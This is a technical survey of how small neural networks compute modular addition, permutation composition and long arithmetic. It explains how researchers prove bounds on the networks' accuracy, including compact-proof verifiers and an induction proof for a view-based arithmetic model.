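*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the hidden layer doubles the angle. The paper's main network has 512 hidden units, uses the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, and gets all 3,481 pairs right. Most units work almost entirely with one frequency, so two angles roughly describe what each of these units does.

- The input phase φ describes what the unit receives, which is roughly cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ).
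- The output phase ψ describes the unit's effect on each answer c, which is proportional to cos(wc + ψ).

Yip and colleagues found that the output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase. The input phases are spread around the whole circle. For frequency 12, neighbouring phases are about 3 degrees apart on average.

To see why this pattern doubles the angle, we can set aside the factor cos(w(a − b)/2), which is the same for every unit of a given frequency. A unit with phase φ then adds ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) to the logit of c, multiplied by a constant for that unit. If we plot this expression against φ, each unit is a rectangle whose height is the value of the curve at the unit's own phase and whose width is the unit's constant. The sum over all the units approximates the area under the curve:

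∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π.

We can check this by substituting θ = w(a + b)/2 + φ. The first factor becomes ReLU(cos θ), and the second becomes cos(2θ − w(a + b − c)), which expands to cos 2θ cos(w(a + b − c)) + sin 2θ sin(w(a + b − c)). The sine term integrates to zero because its values at θ and −θ cancel. That leaves cos(w(a + b − c)) times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2, which is 2/3. If the output phase equalled the input phase, the same calculation would give the original half angle.

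He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the same doubled phase in networks without attention that add modulo 23. They also replaced ReLU in a trained network with other functions. With |x| or x², the network still got every pair right, but with x or x³ its accuracy fell to about 4%, the level of guessing. These results fit the integral, because ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the x/2 term cancels when the phases are spread evenly, so only the |x|/2 term contributes to the output.

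### Bounding the error

Adding up rectangles only approximates the area under a curve, but the curve's steepness limits the error. Yip and colleagues applied this to the |x| half of ReLU. The other half is linear, so its effect is a contribution from a plus a contribution from b, which two short tables can describe.

For the |x| half, the curve's slope is at most 2 in absolute value for all a, b and c. At a distance x from a unit's phase, the curve and the top of the rectangle therefore differ by at most 2x. If a rectangle of width v is centred on its phase, its area is off by at most v²/2. Summing these bounds over all units bounds the total error. Yip and colleagues add a second term because the output phases aren't exactly double the input phases.

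One calculation covers every input, because the limit on the slope doesn't depend on a, b or c. Running all 3,481 pairs through the layer takes on the order of 3,481 × 512 × 128 operations, or 228 million. Yip and colleagues aimed for roughly one operation per weight plus one per pair, or about 69,000. The integration bound takes a few operations per unit once someone has read the phases and widths off the weights.

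The errors in the table are fractions of the integral's average size. A bound of 1 would be no better than assuming the integral is always zero.

| Frequency | True error, from running every input | Guaranteed bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The bounds are 11 to 16 times the true errors. As in the proofs about the largest of four numbers, much of the gap comes from adding up worst cases. Too many rectangles in one place partly offset too few in the next, but Yip and colleagues don't know how to compute this effect efficiently. The phases are also far from evenly spaced. With even spacing and equal widths, the integration part of the bound for frequency 12 would be about 0.10, compared with 0.54 for the real network.

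Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks. In 100 of them, every unit had the same main frequency in its input and its output. These 100 networks had 358 key frequencies in total, and for 82% of those the true errors were all below 0.1. In these cases the typical bound was a little under half the value at which it becomes useless. The method therefore usually gives some information when the input and output frequencies match, but in about a third of the networks, not every unit's frequencies matched.

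### How the network covers its weak inputs

Yip and colleagues found that the pizza formula explains only 86% of the variance in the main network's logits, while the clock formula explains 98%, even though a network with fixed attention supposedly can't use the clock.

The explanation is that most of the units also respond weakly to a second frequency, twice their main one (24 for a unit with frequency 12). The second frequency's input phase is about 2φ + π. In the x/2 half of ReLU, the main frequency cancels but the second doesn't, because its phase changes with φ at the same rate as the phase of the output weights. The second frequency therefore adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)) to the logits.

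When a and b are nearly opposite, cos(w(a − b)) is close to −1, so the extra term favours the right answer where the pizza factor is close to zero. When a = b, the term counts against the right answer, but the pizza factor is at its maximum. If, for example, the extra term has a quarter of the main term's weight, the combined factor is 0.75 for equal inputs and 0.28 for the most nearly opposite ones, compared with 1 and 0.03 without the extra term. The signal therefore depends much less on a − b, which makes the logits look like the clock's. For the |x| half alone, the pizza formula explains 99% of the variance and the clock formula explains 85%.

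Zhong and colleagues had already noticed extra circles in the embedding, which they called "accompanying pizzas". Their formula for these circles has the same form as the extra term. They concluded that the circles hardly matter by the end of training because removing them lowered accuracy only to 99.7%, though that still means about ten wrong pairs out of 3,481.

### What the bound proves

The bound applies to a simplified hidden layer in which each unit has only its main frequency. For each frequency and every a, b and c, it limits how far the |x| half of this layer can be from the integral. The phases and widths come from the trained weights, so the result is about a particular network. But the bound leaves out the second frequencies, the constants added to each unit's input, and the path that bypasses the hidden layer. Yip and colleagues list a bound on the logits that leaves nothing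 out as future work.

Unlike Gross and colleagues, they therefore haven't proved a lower limit on their network's accuracy. Their evidence that the network is always right is still that it gave the correct answer for all 3,481 pairs.

The bounds would be too loose to prove accuracy even if the missing terms were zero. Suppose the four frequencies have equal weight and a = b, so that every pizza factor is 1. On the scale of the integral for the |x| half, which peaks at 4/3, the right answer's logit is ideally about 2.8 higher than the closest wrong answer's. The bounds allow an error of nearly 1.9 in each of these two logits, or about 3.7 in total, although the true errors add up to less than 0.3. The bounds therefore can't rule out a wrong answer.

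An idealised network is easier to prove correct. He et al. did this for a network that uses x² in place of ReLU. They assumed that every frequency has the same number of units, all units have equal strength, and the phases within each frequency balance. For an odd prime p, the logits are then a constant plus a peak of height p/2 at a + b and smaller peaks of height p/4 at 2a and 2b, all on the same scale. If a and b differ, the right answer's peak is twice as high as either of the others. If a and b are equal, all three peaks fall on the right answer. The smaller peaks arise from this network's version of the pizza factor. This proves that the algorithm is correct for every pair, but a trained network meets the assumptions only approximately.

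Training also isn't guaranteed to produce units with a single frequency. He and colleagues found that the frequencies in each unit compete during training, and that the winner depends on the unit's random starting weights. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trace the waves to statistics of the training data, which let each frequency develop almost independently of the others. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training a single unit doesn't always lead to a single frequency, so anyone whose proof relies on single-frequency units has to check for them in each network.

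### One abstract algorithm for many networks

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The original theorem lets us find a number modulo 91 from its remainders modulo 7 and 13. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and the two sets share only one number from 0 to 90. If the remainders are 3 and 10, that number is 10.

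A prime modulus like 59 has no such factors, so McCracken and colleagues replace these sets with "approximate cosets", groups of numbers that lie close together on the circle at a given frequency. At frequency 12, adding 5 to a number moves it only 1/59 of a turn, because 12 × 5 = 60. The group around 0 is therefore 0 itself and its closest neighbors, 5, 10, 54 and 49. At frequency 22, the group is 0, 8, 16, 51 and 43. If the answer is in both groups, it must be 0. A real network adds graded scores instead of intersecting sets, but the principle is similar.

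McCracken and colleagues also proved how many frequencies this takes if they are chosen at random. By their formula, five frequencies have at least a 90% chance of giving a margin above 0.5 for a modulus of 59, on a scale where each cosine has amplitude 1. For a modulus of 59,000, eleven are enough for a margin above 1.1. The number of frequencies in their trained networks grew in a similar way, roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

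McCracken and colleagues' other main theorem states that units in the first layer are active only on approximate cosets. It is weaker than it sounds, because it assumes that each unit computes simple waves, and they acknowledge that any such wave satisfies it. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the theory describes real networks. They replaced first-layer units with fitted waves in networks with one to four layers and a wide range of training settings, and in most cases accuracy didn't fall. This is broad evidence about how such networks tend to work, but it doesn't prove that any one of them gives the right answer for every pair of inputs.

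### Whether the descriptions compete

The clock and the pizza are competing accounts of what reaches the hidden layer. In the clock, the hidden layer receives a point on the circle at the summed angle, while in the pizza it receives the midpoint between the two inputs' points on the circle. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, tested this on the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released as examples of each. Even in the supposed clock network, the inputs to a group of hidden units with the same frequency formed a filled disc, as midpoints do, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of their variation. Hundreds of other networks, with fixed or learned attention, gave nearly identical results. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

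If they are right, the account of the middle of Nanda and colleagues' network needs revising. The exhaustive check of its outputs and the proof that the clock algorithm is correct still hold. The clock formula can also still describe the final logits well, as it did for the network Yip and colleagues studied, so a close fit to the outputs is weak evidence about the steps that produced them.

The other descriptions are compatible. The pizza algorithm specifies that the hidden layer doubles an angle, and numerical integration explains how its units do this. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem describes how the results from different frequencies combine, however the network computes them. It applies to more networks because it specifies less about each one. For example, it doesn't predict that nearly opposite inputs produce a weak signal, or that a second frequency compensates. A proof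 that one particular network is correct on every pair would have to account for both.

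## Composing permutations: rival explanations of the same networks

Researchers have published three accounts of the algorithm that neural networks use to compose permutations. The most recent comes with an attempt to test such accounts by turning them into proofs.

A permutation of five objects rearranges them among five places, and there are 120 ways to do this. The network takes two permutations and has to output the single permutation that has the same effect as doing one and then the other, so the domain has 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs. Unlike in addition, the order matters. Starting with three cards A, B, C, swapping the first two and then the last two gives B, C, A. Making the same swaps in the opposite order gives C, A, B.

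The 120 permutations form a group. This means combining any two gives a member of the group, one member changes nothing, every member has an inverse that undoes it, and (xy)z always equals x(yz). The numbers from 0 to 112 also form a group under addition modulo 113, so both the old task and the new one involve combining two members of a group.

The networks have one hidden layer, usually with 128 units. Each unit stores one number for every permutation that can come first and another for every permutation that can come second. It adds the two numbers for the current pair and applies ReLU. Output weights then turn the units' values into 120 logits.

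### Multiplying matrices

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the networks turn permutations into matrices and multiply them. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each member so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix for the two combined. The simplest representation for permutations uses matrices of 0s and 1s, where a 1 in column 2 and row 4 means that the object in place 2 moves to place 4. The trace of such a matrix, which is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal, is the number of objects that stay where they are.

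1. The network looks up the matrices of the two input permutations.
2. It multiplies them, which gives the matrix of the composition.
3. For each possible answer c, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c. The trace is the logit of c.

If c is right, undoing it returns all five objects to their places, so the trace is 5. Any other c leaves at least two objects out of place, so the trace is at most 3. The algorithm is therefore correct on every pair. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock algorithm is a special case.

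The 5 × 5 matrices are larger than necessary, because they never change a list of five equal numbers. Removing the direction formed by such lists leaves 4 × 4 matrices, the "standard" representation, whose traces are lower by 1. This representation is irreducible, which means it cannot be split into smaller ones. Another irreducible representation, the sign, assigns each permutation a single number, which is 1 if the permutation is made of an even number of swaps and −1 otherwise.

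In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the traces of the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. They also recovered the composed matrices from the hidden layer almost exactly. When they removed the part of the hidden layer that encodes the composed standard matrix, the loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, above the 4.79 expected from guessing. But that part accounts for only 11% of the variance in the units concerned. They also explained how ReLU multiplies the matrices for the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number, but not for the standard representation.

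### Sorting permutations into cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design and came to a different conclusion. They looked at subgroups, sets of permutations that form a group on their own, such as the 24 permutations that leave object 1 in place. If we follow each of these 24 with one fixed permutation, we get a coset, which is also a set of 24. There are five cosets of this kind, one for each place where object 1 can end up. If the fixed permutation comes first instead, each coset contains the permutations that move a particular object to place 1.

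Stander and colleagues found that a typical unit stores the same number for every permutation in a coset. Their example is a unit that tests whether object 5 ends up in place 1.

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the first permutation moves object 5 here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Value if the second permutation moves the object here to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

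If the first permutation moves object 5 to place 2 and the second moves whatever is in place 2 to place 1, the total is −2 + 2 = 0. The total is zero exactly when the two places match, which is when object 5 ends up in place 1. A positive total makes the unit fire, and the output weights then favour answers that put some other object in place 1.

Of the 25 combinations of places, five give zero, ten are positive and ten are negative. ReLU turns the negative totals into zeros too, so when the unit outputs zero, the chance that object 5 is in place 1 is only one in three. A second unit with the signs reversed gives a positive output for the ten negative totals. With such pairs for all 25 combinations of object and place, the network can rule out every wrong answer.

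In 128 networks trained on permutations of five objects and 100 trained on permutations of six, more than 99.2% of the units were at least somewhat concentrated on cosets, most of them very highly. Removing the other units did not change accuracy in 126 of the 128 five-object networks. Stander and colleagues found no sign of stored matrices or matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation. McCracken and colleagues later said this work refuted the claim that networks learn the matrix algorithm for every group.

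### Sharing one set of numbers

The coset account requires the values in a unit to cancel when the places match, but it doesn't specify how large the other totals are or how one unit's values relate to another's. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* that the units share their values.

Wu and colleagues start from the representations. The standard representation's matrices act on a four-dimensional space that contains five evenly spaced vectors, one for each place, and each matrix just permutes these vectors among themselves. They call such a collection of vectors a ρ-set, where ρ stands for the representation. For permutations of four objects, the vectors point to the corners of a tetrahedron.

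The network also learns one direction in this space. Measuring each vector along it gives five numbers, v₁ to v₅, which serve the same purpose as the 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 above. The network has at least one unit for each of the 25 combinations of starting and finishing place, and all these units use the same five numbers.

Suppose an answer c would move the object in place j to place i. The first permutation moves that object to some place s, and the second permutation fills place i from some place t. The unit for j and i outputs max(0, vₜ − vₛ), and this penalty is subtracted from the logit of c. The logit of c is therefore minus the sum of these penalties over the five objects, up to a constant that is the same for all answers.

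For the right answer, s and t are the same for every object, so there is no penalty. For a wrong answer, the places t are the places s in a different order, so the five differences vₜ − vₛ add up to zero. If the five values of v are all different, at least one difference is positive, and the wrong answer is penalized. The right answer therefore always has the lowest penalty, even without the second set of units with reversed signs.

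With the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the smallest penalty for a wrong answer is 2, which occurs when the answer swaps two neighbouring numbers. The margin is therefore 2 on all 14,400 pairs, because the penalties depend only on how an answer differs from the right one. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance.

They also show how the two earlier findings are related. A function on the group can come from a single irreducible representation without being constant on cosets, and vice versa. A unit's stored values have both properties exactly when they come from a ρ-set. Both earlier groups had therefore described the individual units correctly, but neither had explained how the units work together.

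The account also explains why the 50 networks trained by Chughtai and colleagues learned the standard representation much more often than another representation with matrices of the same size. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has five vectors and takes 5² = 25 units. The other needs ten vectors and 100 units. The only representation that none of the 50 networks learned needs 20 vectors, so a full circuit would take 400 units, but these networks have only 128.

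Theory now supports part of the account. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied networks that use x² in place of ReLU and are trained on every pair. Under an approximation that holds early in training, they proved that each unit almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation, in the form Wu and colleagues had seen in individual units. The theorem doesn't show that the units will share one direction or cover every combination of vectors.

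### Why the right answers don't settle it

Running all 14,400 pairs takes a couple of seconds, and Wu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 100% for their networks. That proves the outputs are correct, but it supports all three algorithms equally, because each gives the right answer on every pair.

The logits are only slightly more informative. Counting the objects that c and the true composition send to the same place gives the trace that the matrix algorithm computes. A network that counts shared cosets can therefore produce the same logits as one that multiplies matrices. This is how Stander and colleagues explain the match that Chughtai and colleagues found.

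Stander and colleagues therefore intervened in the networks and checked whether the results fitted the coset account. For example, if only a total of zero matters, changing the sign of both stored numbers should do no harm, but changing the sign of only one should stop them from cancelling. Wu and colleagues later repeated these interventions on 128 networks trained to add modulo 53. The table gives average accuracies.

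| Intervention | Permutations of five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the values for first and second inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Change the sign of both inputs' values | 100% | 99.69% |
| Change the sign of one input's values | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

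The results for permutations match the coset account's predictions. But every intervention also moves accuracy in the same direction in networks that add modulo 53, which can't be using the coset algorithm. Because 53 is prime, the numbers modulo 53 have no subgroups except 0 alone and the whole group. Wu and colleagues conclude that interventions like these can count strongly against an explanation but are weaker evidence for it.

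Replacing ReLU with the absolute value cut the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Stander and colleagues emphasized this result, arguing that the matrix algorithm doesn't predict it. But as in the modular addition networks, only the |x|/2 half of ReLU affects the output. The replacement therefore roughly doubles the logits, which makes a network that is already right more confident and so lowers its loss.

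An intervention can decide between two mechanisms only if they predict different results, and for most of these interventions they don't. Comparing output weights comes closer to deciding between them. Stander and colleagues found an average correlation of 81% between the output weights of units that concentrate on the same coset, and almost none between those of units that merely have related subgroups, even though such units often share a representation. This is hard to explain if only the representation matters, but it fits the shared-vector account, in which the units for one combination of vectors have the same pattern of output weights.

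### Turning an explanation into a verifier

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations with compact proofs, a method Gross and colleagues had used on networks that find the largest of four numbers. Their verifier takes the network's weights and an explanation, given as a list of labels for the hidden units, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy.

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
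2. It finds a lower bound on the idealised network's margin.
3. For each pair of inputs, it finds an upper bound on how much of that lead the real network could lose. This is the most that any wrong answer's logit could be off, plus any shortfall in the right answer's logit.
4. It counts the pairs on which the margin is larger than the possible loss.

For example, suppose the idealised margin is 5. If, in the real network, a wrong answer can gain at most 1.5 and the right answer can lose at most 2, the right answer still leads by at least 1.5, and the pair counts. If these two bounds added up to more than 5, the pair wouldn't count.

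The explanation saves work in step 2. For the ρ-set account, the idealised margin is the same on every pair, so one run of the idealised network is enough. In step 3, computing all 120 logits for each pair would take as long as brute force. The verifier instead compares the real and idealised hidden units and multiplies the size of the difference by a limit on the effect of the output weights. This works because multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results never gives more than the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squares. The verifier thus avoids the factor of 120 in brute force's output layer, which takes about 14,400 × 128 × 120, or 221 million, multiplications.

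The verifier must never return more than the true accuracy, even if the explanation is false. Otherwise someone could submit an "explanation" that asserts an accuracy of 100%. So the verifier checks that the matrices permute the listed vectors and that all the units in a circuit share one direction, rather than trusting the labels. The shortcut in step 2 depends on both properties. If someone labels the units wrongly but consistently, the idealised network may have a good margin, but it will be far from the real network, and few pairs will count.

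Wu and colleagues generate the labels with a clustering program that doesn't always work well, so they run it several times for each network and keep the labels that give the highest bound. Soundness allows this because every bound is valid, whichever labels they use. As with the earlier compact proofs, the bounds are valid for exact arithmetic and don't account for rounding errors.

### Bounds for 100 networks

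Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. Their verifier proved that 45 of the networks were at least 95% accurate. It took 0.75 seconds on average, excluding the time needed to find the labels, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. Three runs of the verifier therefore take longer than one brute-force check, so the method has no practical advantage on a domain of this size, but it is useful as a test of the explanation.

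Wu and colleagues also built a verifier for the coset account. It assumes the worst case for whatever that account leaves open, and it guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network. The idealised networks had positive margins, but the worst-case reductions were larger than those margins. They report no useful bound from the matrix account either. That account doesn't specify how ReLU multiplies the matrices, so it gives a verifier little information to use.

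For the other 55 networks, the bound from the ρ-set account was below 95%, and usually 0%. When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks, they found that 45 don't fit the account. In some, the units don't share one direction. These networks also tend to have higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training stopped at a poorer solution. In others, some combinations of vectors have no unit. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms, much as the modular addition networks approximate an integral.

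That leaves about ten networks that seem to fit the account but have bounds below 95%. The average bound for all 55 networks that fit is 91.7%, so the bounds for these ten average between 54% and 77%. For them, the explanation may be right and the bound too loose.

The account fits fewer of the networks trained on other groups. It doesn't fit 48% of those trained on permutations of four objects, or 78% of those trained on the 60 even permutations of five objects, where the smallest ρ-sets are large compared with the group. Wu and colleagues also couldn't prove a meaningful limit on the loss, even for networks whose accuracy they could bound well. The version they published in 2025 has a more cautious title, *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, and describes the work as a step towards unifying the earlier accounts.

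### Whether a failed proof refutes an explanation

A bound of 0% can mean that the explanation is false, that it is true but leaves too much out, or that the proof's worst-case assumptions are too pessimistic. The coset account had a bound of 0% for all the networks, yet Wu and colleagues found that the units in every network they examined do concentrate on cosets. They accept that a poor bound isn't strong evidence against an explanation, and that some of the worst-case assumptions in their coset verifier may have been more pessimistic than necessary. Someone else might find a better proof from the same account.

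Wu and colleagues say they discovered the gaps in their account by trying and failing to prove bounds. All 100 networks give the right answers, so testing outputs would not have distinguished those that fit the account from those that don't. The researchers used the low bounds to choose which networks to inspect, and the inspection provided the evidence that the account was wrong for those networks.

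A high bound is much stronger evidence, because the verifier computes it by comparing the real hidden units with the idealised ones, and it can be high only if they are close. The bound is strictly a theorem about outputs, like the result of running every pair. But for those 45 networks, the proof also supports the claim that the real and idealised mechanisms agree up to a tolerance, which a count of right answers can't do.

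Each new account needs its own verifier and its own argument that the verifier is sound, and researchers have so far written these by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to using compact proofs on larger models.

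## Arithmetic on numbers of any length

There are infinitely many sums of numbers of any length, so a network can't be run on all of them, as it can on all the pairs of permutations. A finite check can still be enough if each step of the computation reads only a small piece of the problem and all the possible pieces can be listed.

When a pupil adds two numbers on paper, each column contains two digits and perhaps a carried 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 different columns. A pupil who handles all 200 correctly, and always moves on to the next column, will get every sum right, however long the numbers are. A neural network is harder to check this way because it usually keeps other information from step to step, which can change how it treats a column it has handled correctly before.

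### Resetting the memory at each call

Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, removed this carried information from the Neural Programmer-Interpreter. This kind of network reads a scratch pad through a few pointers and chooses a small program to run next, such as one that writes a digit or moves the pointers. At every step it also updates a hidden state, a list of numbers that depends on all the steps before. It learns from complete records of correct runs rather than from questions and answers.

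In the original version of this network, the addition program loops over the columns and keeps its hidden state throughout. By the end of a 5,000-digit sum, the hidden state has been updated thousands of times, and we can find its value only by running the network. Cai and colleagues changed the training records so that the program adds one column and then calls itself to do the rest. Every call starts with the hidden state at zero, so the network treats the remaining columns as a new, shorter sum. Each call takes a fixed number of steps, and only finitely many different calls can occur.

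The proof must then show that the network is right on the base cases, where the program stops without calling itself, and that it correctly applies the reduction rules, which turn each problem into a smaller one. It follows by induction that the network is right on problems of every size.

The change also made the networks more accurate. The table gives results for bubble sort, which repeatedly passes along a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. The training lists had at most two numbers, and each figure comes from 30 random lists.

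| Length of list | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recursion | 100% | 6.7% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One recursive call | 100% | 23% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Three recursive calls | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row is still a sampled test. Thirty runs without an error at a given length are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. To get a proof, Cai and colleagues needed V, the set of all cases that can arise for the network within one call. They derived V from the correct program, not from the network.

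1. They list everything the network could see when the main program starts, for any valid input.
2. For each of these, they look up the correct next step and work out what the network could see after it.
3. If that step calls another program, they trace that program in the same way.
4. They repeat this until nothing new turns up.

They then check that the network takes the correct step in every case in V. If V left out 9 + 9 with an incoming carry, the check would give no guarantee for any sum that contains such a column. Including impossible cases is also a problem, because the correct program may not define what to do in them. Running the correct program on many random inputs and collecting the cases that occur would be easier, but it could miss a rare case.

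Once V is known, a few well-chosen problems may be enough to cover it. Cai and colleagues used 20,181 problems for addition, assuming that the two numbers have the same length and no leading zeros. They used 73 graphs for putting the nodes of a graph in order, and a single list of ten numbers for the sorting method quicksort. All the networks they checked passed.

For bubble sort, the proof applies only to a variant of the network in the table, although the original also sorted every list in the tests. The original takes the digits themselves as input, which makes V much harder to construct. The variant takes four yes-or-no facts: whether the first of the two numbers is at most the second, whether each of the two pointers is inside the list, and whether all the passes are finished. With these inputs, one list of ten numbers covers every case.

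The weakest part of the method is the derivation of V, which Cai and colleagues did by hand. A mistake there would leave a gap that the check can't detect. They suggested automating this step, and noted that the method doesn't work for inputs like handwritten digits, because there are too many possible images to list.

### Three cells at a time

*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) uses the same idea to prove that a language model's arithmetic is exact at every length. The model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, has about 0.8 billion parameters and accepts both text and images. It works on a sheet, a grid of cells that are each blank or hold a digit. A conventional program, the runtime, gives it a small picture of three cells and a token that names the operation. In one forward pass, the model outputs the results, such as a digit and a carry, and usually the next operation. The runtime writes the results on the sheet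 and moves to the next three cells. The model's input never includes the rest of the sheet or its own earlier outputs.

Unlike handwritten digits, each digit here always has exactly the same image, so the possible pictures can be listed. For addition, the top cell is blank or holds a carried 1, and the two cells below it are each blank or hold one of ten digits. That makes 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 pictures, which Mohsenvand calls views.

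| Operation | Views |
|---|---|
| Column addition | 242 |
| The five operations of long multiplication | 1,553 |
| Column subtraction | 242 |
| Estimating a digit of a quotient | 400 |
| Lowering that estimate by 1 | 9 |
| Total | 2,446 |

Mohsenvand used a web browser on a laptop to run the model on all 2,446 views. The run took three and a half minutes, and the model was right on every view.

To add 957 and 68, the model goes through five steps.

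| Carry | Top digit | Bottom digit | Output | Result on the sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blank | 7 | 8 | 15 | write 5, carry 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 12 | write 2, carry 1 |
| 1 | 9 | blank | 10 | write 0, carry 1 |
| 1 | blank | blank | 1 | write 1 |
| blank | blank | blank | halt | 1025 |

A sum of two 1,000-digit numbers takes about a thousand steps, but each step shows one of the same 242 views.

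Division is harder to fit into three cells, because the next digit of the quotient can depend on every digit of a long divisor. The model estimates this digit from the first two digits of what remains of the dividend and the first digit of the divisor. A theorem in Donald Knuth's textbook on algorithms shows that the estimate, capped at 9, is never too low and at most 2 too high if the divisor's first digit is at least 5. If that digit is smaller, the model first multiplies the dividend and divisor by a factor that raises it to at least 5. This leaves the quotient unchanged.

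To compute 4,100 ÷ 59, the model first divides 410 by 59. Dividing 41 by 5 gives an estimate of 8, but 8 × 59 = 472 is more than 410, so the subtraction ends with a borrow. The model lowers the estimate to 7 and adds 59 back. The result is still negative, so it repeats this step and gets 6, with 56 left over. For the next digit, it divides 560 by 59. The estimate of 9 is correct, so the answer is 69 with remainder 29.

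With the same operations, the model also finds square roots and greatest common divisors.

### From the views to every input

Mohsenvand's first theorem explains why the 2,446 checks are enough. Let cₜ be the state of the computation after t steps, which includes everything on the sheet and the position of the view. Let f(v) be the model's output on a view v. Each step has the form

cₜ₊₁ = paint(cₜ, f(view(cₜ))),

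where "view" picks out the three cells and "paint" is what the runtime does with the model's output. The reference run is the same computation with a table of correct outputs, T, in place of f. The theorem states that if f(v) = T(v) on every view that occurs in a reference run, the model's run is identical to the reference run at every step, for every input.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps and doesn't depend on the number of digits. Both runs start from the same sheet. If their sheets still match after t steps, the runtime shows the same view in both runs. Since this view occurs in a reference run, f and T give the same output for it. The runtime therefore writes the same thing in both runs, and the sheets still match after t + 1 steps. In the terms used for Euclid's algorithm, the loop invariant is that the model's sheet matches the reference sheet.

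The converse also holds if different outputs always leave different states. A model that is wrong on even one view that can occur will then differ from the reference run on some input. Suppose it failed only on 5 over 6 with no incoming carry. It would pass 2,445 of the 2,446 checks and get about 95% of random ten-digit sums right. But a random 1,000-digit sum contains that column about five times on average, so the model would get fewer than 1% of 1,000-digit sums right.

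Mohsenvand proved the theorem in Lean. The formal statement covers any network that computes its output from the view alone, so it doesn't include this network's weights. The run over the 2,446 views connects the theorem to this network.

### A margin of 3.02

Unlike the compact proofs, Mohsenvand's check accounts for rounding errors, because it ran on the same laptop and software that do the sums. But small changes in how the model runs can shift its logits.

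The third theorem states how large a shift in the logits is harmless. If the margin is above 2τ, the right answer stays ahead when each logit changes by up to τ, because its own logit falls by at most τ and any wrong answer's logit rises by at most τ. The smallest margin over all 2,446 views is 3.02, on 5 + 6 with no incoming carry, so any change of less than 1.51 in each logit is harmless. Combined with the induction, this means that every run remains exact as long as the logits stay within that limit at every step.

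The limit matters when the model works on several calculations at once, because batching changes the rounding. The check runs one view per forward pass, but in use a pass can process up to 32. Mohsenvand put every view into random batches of 2, 4 and 32, and no logit moved by more than 1.09. That is below 1.51, but there are far too many possible batches to test them all, so the guarantee for batched runs assumes that no untested batch has a much larger effect.

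The check has to be repeated on other hardware. By default, when the software runs on a different graphics processor, it rechecks only the tenth of each table with the smallest margins. That is a sensible way to look for errors, but it isn't a proof, because a large enough change can make even a large margin negative. When Mohsenvand compressed the weights of an earlier version to 4 bits, some margins fell from +9.4 to −8.9. Running all 2,446 views on the new processor would restore the guarantee.

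### When a step can read the steps before it

Language models usually do long arithmetic by writing out their working, called a chain of thought, and they can read all the earlier steps as they write each new one. The second theorem states that in this setting no finite set of tests can guarantee that a model is right at every length.

Mohsenvand proves it by constructing networks that pass any given tests and fail later. The task is almost trivial. There are two states, u and v, and one event, which never changes the state. The run starts in u, so the right answer is always u. The network has a lookup that gives the right answer a logit of R. It also has an attention head that adds

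4Rk / (eᶜ + n)

to the logit of the wrong answer, v. Here n is the number of tokens after the first one, k is how many of them are events, and c is a constant in the weights that determines how much attention the first token gets. In a long run about half the tokens are events, so this amount approaches 2R and eventually exceeds R. The larger c is, the longer that takes. The table gives the two logits, as multiples of R, for a network with eᶜ = 2,003.

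| Step | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.006 |
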